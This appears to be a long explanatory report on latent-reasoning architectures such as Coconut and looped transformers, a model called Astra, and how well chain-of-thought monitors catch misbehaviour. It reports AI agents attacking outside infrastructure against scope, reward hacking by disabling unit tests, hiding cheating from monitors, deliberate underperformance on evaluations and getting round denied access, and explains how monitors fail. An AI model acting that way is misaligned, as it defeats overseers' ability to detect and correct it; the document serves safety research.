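| Vectors from the start, without stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Nothing, without stages | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

Written reasoning was clearly more accurate than Coconut in maths, although Coconut took only about a third as many steps. Coconut's vectors still helped, since they scored 10 points higher than pause tokens.

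Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but pause tokens did nearly as well, and so did a model with nothing between question and answer. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the staged training rather than from the vectors. The vectors also didn't help without the stages, so Coconut depended on written reasoning to start reasoning without words. Hao told Quanta Magazine that Coconut might do better if it reasoned in vectors from the beginning of its training instead of being adapted from a finished model.

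### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the ProsQA result. The problems consist of made-up facts such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model has to find a chain of them that leads from a name to the right category. Many chains never reach it. Someone who writes out a chain has to choose one branch at each fork, and may discover too late that the choice was wrong. A breadth-first search instead extends every branch by one step, then by another, until one reaches the right category.

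In one example, the facts lead from Alex to four categories. Hao and colleagues let the model compute one vector, then made it continue in words and looked at the probabilities. "Lempus", one of the four categories, was the most probable at 33%. After two vectors, the most probable was "rorpus" at 87%, which follows from "grimpus", another of the four. The model had apparently kept "grimpus" as a possible step even when "lempus" was more probable. Hao and colleagues conclude that one vector can hold several possible next steps.

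Theorists have shown how this could work. The first vector would be the average of the vectors for all categories one step from Alex, the second the average for those two steps away, and so on. A single token can't hold such an average because it stands for only one category.

The probabilities are weak evidence that GPT-2 does it, though, because any language model that is unsure of the next word spreads its probability over several candidates, whether or not it is following them all. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) argues that nobody had shown that Coconut needs the supposed search to solve the problems, and finds that the model settles on its final answer early.

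*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) directly tested whether models needed the vectors by interfering with them. A model fine-tuned from an ordinary pretrained model, as in the original experiment, did not need them for its performance. It had learned a shortcut, working out the answer in a single forward pass and then copying it from vector to vector. That fits the high ProsQA scores of the models that had no vectors.

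A vector can hold several branches of a search, but a model may not use it that way if it has an easier route to the answer. Concurrent work cited in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found breadth-first search on ProsQA in models that learned from scratch to reason in vectors, but not in fine-tuned ones. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that a modified training scheme can reduce Coconut's reliance on shortcuts.

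### Running the same layers again

Coconut moves a vector from one position to the next. A looped transformer stays at the same position and sends the vectors through the same layers again before it chooses a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind called Huginn. It has eight layers, and the middle four form the loop:

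$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The first two layers, *P*, turn the input tokens *x* into vectors *e*. The four-layer looping block *R* combines *e* with its own previous output, *s*, to produce a new *s*. The initial value, *s*₀, is random. After *r* loops, the last two layers, *C*, turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats, although the model has only eight.

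Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to methods that start from a guess and improve it gradually. These methods must use the data at every step, which is why *R* receives *e* each time. After choosing a token, the model restarts the loop from new random numbers. It can still write an ordinary chain of thought, but it does more computation before each token.

In one failed training run, Huginn learned to ignore *s*, so 32 loops were no better than one. The successful run varied the number of loops at random, with an average of 32, so that users could later choose how many to run.

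Later models are larger or have seen more text, but they loop less. Ouro comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, and Loopie from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*

| Model | Parameters | Loops | Training text | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | 0.8 trillion tokens | School maths rose from 0% with 1 loop to 35% with 32 |
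| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 | 7.7 trillion tokens | About level with ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters |
| Loopie | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 | 0.8 trillion tokens in the comparison | Beat an ordinary model of 30 billion, 3 billion active, after equal training time |

Huginn wrote out its steps in the maths test, so its score shows how much looping helps when combined with written reasoning, not how well it works alone. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, nearly stopped improving after eight loops, while maths scores kept improving well beyond that.

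Ouro gained most on problems with several steps. The smaller version scored 82% on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 60% for an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, but it scored 6 points lower than that model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues explained the difference with separate experiments, in which looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter but looped ones were better at combining facts.

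### What a loop costs

Reusing layers saves memory, because the computer stores them only once, but it doesn't save computation. The machine-learning author Raschka explains in an account of looped models that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. A fair test therefore has to compare a looped model with an ordinary one that takes the same amount of computation to train. Gao and colleagues argue that this means comparing Ouro's larger model with an ordinary one of about 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion.

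Loopie was an attempt to pass such a test. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks and each token uses only a few of them, so only a tenth of Loopie's parameters are active at a time. Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Huginn and Ouro run a whole block of layers before repeating it. Because Loopie stores fewer layers, each chip could process twice as much text at once during training, and Gao and colleagues used the time saved to make the model wider. Loopie performed worse than the larger ordinary model at first, but better after about 600 billion tokens.

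However, the two models matched in measured training time. By a simple count, Loopie performed about 1.42 times as many operations per token. Its advantage therefore comes partly from better use of the hardware, and a developer with different chips or software might not see the same benefit.

Other comparisons show a small gain or none. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that looping made models without experts worse at equal compute. A looped mixture-of-experts model slightly beat an unlooped model without experts, but an unlooped mixture-of-experts model did better than both. Raschka describes a newer study, SMELT, which kept compute per token, parameters and working memory roughly equal and estimated that looping saved 6.8% to 18% of the training compute.

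The next question for anyone worried about hidden reasoning is how far the number of loops can rise. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained models with four layers and up to 12 loops and found that accuracy followed a simple rule:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

*D* is the effective depth (layers times loops), and α and β are constants for each task. Under this rule, going from one loop to two adds as much accuracy as going from six to twelve.

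More loops can also make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but cut them to four after sudden jumps in the training error. Gao and colleagues found that the second loop brought by far the largest benefit and stopped there. In a mixture of experts, later loops tend to reuse the same experts, which wastes the extra computation. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) corrected for this and trained models with 9 to 12 loops. With roughly equal compute, a model of 700 million parameters did best with five loops, but its average score rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. Without the limit on compute, a larger model kept improving up to nine loops and gained more than 5 points.

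When people use the model, each loop also adds to the delay before each token and to the memory needed for stored activations, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. A company might still accept many loops for its hardest problems, and *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a model whose average score rose from 36.6 to 46.9 when its users ran five loops instead of one. But so far the economics have favoured a handful of loops over hundreds.

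### Sending a vector with every token

A looped transformer still has to send its results back to the bottom layer as a token. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer sends the top-layer vector as well. It chooses a token as usual and then combines the two into the next input:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer vector from the previous position, and $e_t$ is the vector for the token the model just chose. $W^H$ and $W^G$ are grids of numbers learned in training. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and the circled dot multiplies the two lists number by number, so the token scales each part of the vector separately.

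This adds less than 1% to the computation needed for each token, whereas every extra loop repeats a block of layers. Training is difficult, however, because the vectors have to come from earlier positions. Wang and colleagues therefore run the whole text through the network more than once. The first pass uses only tokens. The second gives each position the vector computed at the previous position in the first pass, so the network can still process all positions in parallel. The researchers use the extra passes only in the last quarter of training. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept it stable for 30 steps of feedback, and other checks found similar stability over 1,000 steps. Errors in the vectors therefore don't have to build up, but preventing this takes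 special training.

The models had 1 billion parameters. After further training to follow instructions, the best feedback model solved 73.1% of the GSM8k problems. An ordinary model trained on the same 400 billion tokens solved 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion solved 70.1%. Training the feedback model took about as much computing as training an ordinary one on 600 billion tokens. With its feedback switched off, it solved 68.1%, so the vectors themselves were useful.

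The feedback also shortened the model's written reasoning at first, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors. The effect became much weaker after the model learned to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the examples it learned from came from models that write everything out. If so, a model that learned from its own attempts might keep its written reasoning short, but they haven't tested this.

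The two designs have similar names for "recurrence", but the difference between them matters to people who want to read a model's reasoning. Looping multiplies only the computation between one token and the next. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the vector bypasses the token, so opaque serial depth can keep growing for as long as the model writes. Over 1,000 tokens, it could be 1,000 times as great as in an ordinary model with the same layers, even though the text from both would look like normal reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes chains of thought harder to monitor. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) passes on even more information by including the outputs of individual parts of the layers.

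### What OpenAI has said about Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model is a looped transformer. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. The table separates what OpenAI had confirmed that month from what others had reported or guessed.

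| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" | Public statement by Pachocki |
| Astra is a looped transformer | The Information's source. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied it |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning legible | The Information. News coverage also attributes this to OpenAI staff, but Pachocki's statement doesn't mention it |
| Astra runs three or four loops | A guess in the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* |

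*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also reports that The Information likened the design to Huginn's. If the comparison is accurate, Astra would carry no extra vector from one token to the next. Pachocki's statement doesn't settle this, because it gives a ratio but not the number of layers in GPT-4, and an ordinary model with more layers would also fit that ratio.

Looped models can still write out a chain of thought, and Astra does. The loops take place before each token, including every token of that chain. Some coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that a looped model produces natural language only in its final answer. Kahn also cited savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, far more than studies have found when comparing looped and ordinary models at equal compute.

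Raschka disputes the alarm, arguing that adding ordinary layers has the same effect. A 22-layer model looped twice and a 44-layer model do equally long computations between tokens, and people can't read either computation. Raschka accepts that more loops might let a model write less, but expects the same of any larger model. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger Sol model to do equally well, and nobody seems to consider Sol alarmingly opaque for using fewer.

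The comparison holds for two finished models of equal depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was more worried about what OpenAI could do next. In a reply quoted in the forum post, he pointed out that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. It is harder to add layers to a finished ordinary model. A developer could train a looped model with few loops to save compute and then run it with more, perhaps after a little extra training.

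Such a dial is possible, since Huginn's users can choose the number of loops and the model still works with 64. But Huginn was trained with widely varying numbers of loops. A model that always ran two loops in training might gain nothing from a third, or get worse. The published models also gain less from each additional loop, which makes it less likely that a company would want hundreds. Whether Astra has a useful dial depends on how OpenAI trained it, which Pachocki didn't explain in his statement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

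Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objected that a limit on depth doesn't offer much protection. Irving had asked experts on circuits, the mathematical models behind the theory of what transformers can compute, and they agreed that a limit has to be very low to rule out much. Irving called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The shuffling experiments partly support this, since eight layers were enough to track about 110 rearrangements without writing anything down.

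Some proposed limits are much looser. Fabien Roger suggested that a model relies mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses readable words. Such a limit is of little use until people agree on how to count operations. Roger estimated that one pass through the older GPT-3 involves about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. By Redwood Research's way of counting, one pass through a model with 60 layers involves about 5,160 steps, which would allow only 19.

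Even doubling a model's depth could matter. According to the forum post, experiments with open models suggested that a model with 1.3 times as many layers could solve problems twice as long without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, a model twice as deep could handle problems about six times as long. According to the post, the exact figure is very uncertain because the models also differed in other ways, and repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

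## What overseers lose when reasoning cannot be read

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the security evaluation of July 2026, a record of their commands could show what they did, but not whether they knew it was off limits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that one agent wrote in its chain of thought that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Without that passage, investigators could have concluded that the agents had misunderstood what was allowed.

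The investigators read this text only afterwards. To catch misbehaviour sooner, developers use monitors, which are usually other language models instructed to look for signs of it. A monitor can read the chain of thought, the model's actions (commands, file edits and final answers) or both. If models reasoned in vectors, or in text that nobody could follow, monitors would have only the actions. Comparing monitors that read the chain of thought with monitors that read only the actions therefore gives a rough estimate of what overseers would lose.

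### Catching a plan to cheat

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was trained to complete partly finished programs so that they passed their unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. The model sometimes tampered with the tests because this was easier than fixing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. At two points in training, the model found a hack that worked in nearly every task, and it kept using each one until staff fixed the flaw that allowed it.

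The researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, look for hacks. It caught far more of them when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions than when it saw only the actions. The reasoning model often wrote out its plans, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". In one case, it wrote that it could make the software skip every test, and then added the code to do so. According to *CoT Monitoring*, the full paper, the monitored model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, so a weaker model was able to supervise a stronger one. OpenAI expects the chain of thought to become more useful as models do more complex work, because a deliberate bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code unless the model has written that it is planting one.

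The researchers then tried to prevent cheating by lowering the model's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the chain of thought begins "Nothing problematic here" and discusses possible causes of a bug. The model then replaces the failing check with a line that does nothing.

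The penalty applied to what the model wrote in its chain of thought, so the model could avoid it either by not cheating or by cheating without saying so, and training rewarded both. The monitor in this experiment saw only the chain of thought, and one that also read the edits might well have noticed the missing check. But the chain of thought had lost most of its value as evidence, and OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on it.

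### Training that reaches the chain by accident

Following this advice may not be enough, because developers still train the answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this training can also obscure the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this "feedback spillover" can happen. First, a model's answer tends to match its chain, so training that penalises answers that mention cheating also discourages the chains that lead to them. Second, the same network weights produce both kinds of text, so a habit learned for answers can carry over to the reasoning. In either case, a model could keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

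This weakens one of the main arguments for trusting the chain of thought, which is that it may contain things a model has learned to keep out of its answers. Every developer trains answers to be acceptable, so leaving the chain of thought untrained is not enough to avoid the risk of spillover. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, it is unclear whether spillover could also lead a model to encode its reasoning.

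Developers have also trained on chains of thought by mistake. OpenAI disclosed that it had done this with several of its models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

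Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds OpenAI's evidence mostly reassuring. The model that graded the attempts gave much the same rewards whether or not it saw the chain of thought, and tests of monitorability gave similar results before and after the affected training. But both checks could miss a small, specific effect. The grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model wrote about wanting power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, this would affect only 15 in every million training attempts. The model might still learn to leave out such remarks, and the rest of its reasoning would look the same as before. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such worrying statements at perhaps 3%, and thought that spillover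 from the answers could easily matter more.

### Three kinds of test

To tell whether a model has become harder to monitor, researchers need cases where they know what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents three ways to construct such cases.

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the prompt and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. In one, the model answers questions about cybersecurity after learning that nobody will deploy it if it turns out to know too much. If it now gets more answers wrong, the warning must be the cause, and the monitor should find signs of this. One chain made it plain: "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
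- **Process tests** use problems that have only a few possible solutions. If a maths problem requires one of a handful of theorems, a model that solves it has presumably used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks whose results reveal what happened. If a coding task is impossible and the code still passes every test, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

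An intervention test shows how often the warning changed the model's answers, but not which wrong answers were deliberate. A process test can give a low score to a model that did the key step in its activations, which is fair because the monitor could not have seen that step.

Guan and colleagues combine two rates into a single score, which they call g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

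The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases it clears. The table shows an invented example in which a model attempts a task 1,000 times and cheats in 100 of those attempts.

| Monitor | Cheating flagged | Honest attempts cleared | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
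| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 95% | 93.5% | 0.76 |
| Nearly perfect | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0.98 |

A monitor that never flags anything scores almost as high on accuracy as the fairly good one, because most attempts are honest. Another common measure, F1, changes with how often the model cheats, even if the monitor stays the same. For the nearly perfect monitor, F1 is 0.99 when the model cheats half the time and about 0.66 when it cheats once in a hundred attempts. A model that cheated less than its predecessor would therefore seem harder to monitor. The product of the two rates doesn't depend on how often the model cheats.

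The score also doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary use. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, the nearly perfect monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case, and its score will still be 0.98.

On these tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions, and a monitor that read everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues treat the action-only score as a guide to how well monitoring would work if models switched to neuralese, and that score was generally low. Scores were higher when the chain of thought was longer. The tests also partly account for strange or drifted wording, which lowers the score if it hides something the monitor needs.

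OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitorability did not fall materially during two large reinforcement learning runs, though two runs are limited evidence. Most models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitors did very badly on a task about flattering the user. Asking models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" helped, mainly because the models' new chains of thought revealed more than their replies.

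### Astra compared with Sol

The results were less encouraging nine months later, when OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. The monitor was the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When it read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths. It scored higher on Astra when it read only the actions, but generally lower when it read everything, as OpenAI's own monitoring system does.

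At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test, mainly because its chains are shorter and more of them are empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, especially for long chains. Two tests were exceptions. In one, a medical question included a patient's opinion, which influenced Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that seemed unrelated to that opinion. Astra's chains also described one kind of cheating on code as ordinary tidying up, while Sol's were more likely to describe it as getting round a rule.

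Astra's higher scores from actions alone are only partly good news. The improvement was real in two tests, where Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In two others, the difference came largely from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In a test that involved leaking confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it was worse than Sol at hiding the leak, not because it tried less hard.

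Astra can also control the wording of its reasoning much better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI measures this by giving a model a problem along with an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. In earlier work, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their chains of thought and got worse at it with additional training, but Astra got better at it during reinforcement learning.

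Outside overseers can read even less of the reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra through OpenAI's public interface, where it received summaries of the reasoning. It found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Apollo Research had no access to Sol's chains of thought, so it had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

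OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture are not "differentially" responsible for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the chains. Astra's control improved along with what it can do without writing anything, but OpenAI is still investigating the causes. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Jakub Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

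Redwood Research considers it unclear why Astra is less monitorable, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

The two positions are closer than they look. OpenAI's statement in the system card is about control over wording, while Redwood Research discusses monitorability as a whole, which fell mainly because the chains got shorter. A deeper model can do more before it needs to write, so depth could shorten the chains even if it had no special effect on control. "Differentially" may also mean only that the new architecture affects control no more than any other change that makes a model more capable. If so, architecture could still have contributed by making Astra more capable.

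The published tests can't settle the question, because Astra and Sol differ in training and, reportedly, in architecture. Researchers would need to compare two models with the same training but different depths. Until someone does, OpenAI's confidence is based largely on evidence outsiders haven't seen, and Redwood Research's suspicion is based on little more than the fact that the two changes happened together.

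The decline worries people inside OpenAI, whatever its cause. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper on monitorability, now works there. According to The Stack, he wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

### Readable steps that explain little

Even a long chain of reasoning in plain English can mislead. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models often follow the hint without mentioning it. Other researchers have found that some models keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

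Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes stronger doubts. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Another study found that 30% to 60% of the steps in several open models' solutions to maths problems had minimal effect on the answer. Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, in which the words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says the company's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone can check this in the chain of thought OpenAI released for the model's solution to a famous maths problem. But the released text was a summary that two human experts produced with another model's help.

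The words in a model's reasoning matter when each step depends on the last. When He and colleagues replaced their models' running results with filler, the models could no longer track long series of rearrangements, so the mumbling theory can't be right for every task. But a reader may be unable to tell which steps depend on the words.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributes. They stopped a model's solution just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

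$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here *V* is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, *s*, and *Q* is the chance once the model has added the step *a*. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to a wrong sign. The chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The two remarks look equally important from the text alone.

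Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. With extra training, a model came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but it remained poor on solutions with right ones.

A step can be necessary and still have a low advantage. Someone working out how many apples a cafeteria has left may need to write "23 − 20 = 3", but if they would write it nearly every time, the step hardly changes their chance of success. Advantage therefore identifies the turning points in a solution but misses the routine steps. Most of the models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems were in maths.

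A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation of how a model reached its answer. A plan to disable a test in a chain is reason enough to investigate, whether or not the plan caused the model to act. The results of Du and colleagues matter more when a chain mentions both a bad reason and a good one for the same action, and someone has to decide which one the model acted on. They also show that when a chain mentions no bad reason, this is weak evidence that the model didn't act on one.

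### When the reasoning has to show

The best reply to these doubts is that models didn't need written reasoning in the experiments with hints, because a model can copy an expert's answer without writing anything down. If a task is too hard to do in one pass, the model has to write down its intermediate results, and a monitor can look for them. METR (2025) reported that, on hard science questions, models failed to hide their reasoning without losing significant accuracy.

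OpenAI found much the same with Astra. It chose maths problems that Astra needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and told Astra to solve them secretly during programming work. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything always detected this. The test favoured the monitor, which was instructed to look for irrelevant maths. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

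That limit gives less protection as models improve. Astra can solve much longer maths problems than Sol without writing out any reasoning, so many tasks that once required visible reasoning no longer do. Some harmful choices, such as deciding to give a wrong answer, have never required much reasoning. The limit also applies only if long reasoning has to pass through text, which would not be true of a model that passed vectors from one token to the next.

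### What actions reveal on their own

OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could flag many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning, because the actions themselves are incriminating. Other behaviour looks innocent when judged by actions alone, as the table shows.

| Behaviour | Evidence in the actions | What the chain of thought might add |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking another company's systems | The attack itself | Whether the agent knew it was out of bounds |
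| Disabling a unit test | The edited test, if the monitor checks it | Whether the edit was meant as a cheat |
| Planting a subtle bug | Code that resembles an honest mistake | The plan to plant it |
| Failing an evaluation on purpose | A wrong answer | The decision to get it wrong |
| Behaving well because of a suspected test | Good behaviour | The suspicion |

The fourth of these, called sandbagging, is a serious problem for developers because they decide what safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do. A model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous knowledge gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks the knowledge. It could also do poor work on safety research, and nobody could be sure from its actions that it was capable of better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes evaded the company's monitors, particularly when its task was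 to underperform.

Reading an agent's chain of thought and watching its actions also work better together. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) points out that an agent whose reasoning nobody reads can think carefully about how to make its actions look harmless. If nobody watches its actions, it can do something obviously harmful that takes little planning. Overseers who can no longer read the reasoning may therefore also learn less from the actions.

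The last row of the table affects how much anyone can learn from safety tests. When OpenAI had Astra and Sol repeat more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Because OpenAI could read the reasoning, it set those cases aside and compared the models on the rest. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This check would have been impossible without readable reasoning, and even with it, the check can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

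The flags have a related weakness, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these simulations by judging the chain of thought. A model that writes less about its intentions may get fewer flags without behaving any better. Astra also did better than Sol in other tests, which depend on what the models did. When it met a barrier, such as a denied request for access, it looked for a way round in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for Sol. Astra probably does behave better than Sol, but the chain of thought has become a less reliable measure of how much better.

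## Translating a model's internal states into words

Anything that affects a model's answer but never appears in its chain of thought must still be somewhere in its activations. If people could translate activations reliably, a model that reasons in vectors might be no harder to oversee than one that writes out all its reasoning. Several methods already turn activations into words, but it is hard to tell when the words are right.

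### The logit lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist described in a 2020 blog post. It applies the unembedding matrix, which normally turns a model's final vector into token probabilities, to a vector from an earlier layer. This produces a probability for every token and requires no training and very little computation. Wendler and colleagues used the method to look for English in the middle layers of Llama-2.

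Researchers can test whether these tokens are a translation by applying the lens to reasoning whose meaning they already know. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still answered in English. They then asked it 50 questions, each with two hidden steps. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California.

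While the model was writing a word in cipher, the lens often gave the English word, most reliably around layer 58 of 80. Fang and Marks used this to build a decoder that needs no knowledge of the cipher. It takes the lens's top token at each position, drops repeats and has a small language model rewrite the result as a paragraph. A larger model scores the paragraph by comparing it with the true reasoning. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, and keeping only the tokens that the lens scored highly improved the paragraphs further.

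ROT-13 is an easy case because the model learned it from translations of English reasoning, through a light form of fine-tuning that may have left its English concepts largely intact. Fang and Marks warn that a code learned through reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly.

### Vectors in place of written steps

Coconut's vectors are a harder test because they replace the text altogether. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* examines Coconut and a related method, CODI, which trains a model's vectors to match the activations of a model that writes out its steps. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers applied the logit lens to Coconut's vectors, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the minutes she spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total.

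The researchers searched the top ten tokens of each vector for a complete correct solution. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right, when they also counted numbers from the question. As a control, they searched for solutions to five other problems, and the best of these turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. The token lists were therefore not so broad that a search would find a solution to any problem.

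They also devised a test that doesn't require a known solution. They guess which calculation produced the number in a vector, change a number in the question and check whether the vector changes to match. If Carmen took 12 minutes over each crossword, for example, the 30 should become 36. For Coconut on GPT-2, 93% of correct answers had a full chain of steps in which every step passed at least one of three such checks, and 67% had a chain that passed all three. With a larger model, Coconut's figures were up to 49 percentage points lower.

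The researchers don't claim that the models used the decoded steps. Both methods trained models on written solutions, which may have made their vectors resemble words. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start could be much harder to read. There is less evidence on looped models. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* cites work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who looked for intermediate results in one such model. They only looked where the answer was correct, and they didn't look for a full solution.

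### Leaving a model only the readable part

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on a Google model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. If nobody can read these vectors, the model's opaque serial depth can reach 608,016 steps, 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. The model usually makes only 12 to 16 revisions, which cuts the figure to about a third. If people can read the vectors, the depth is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

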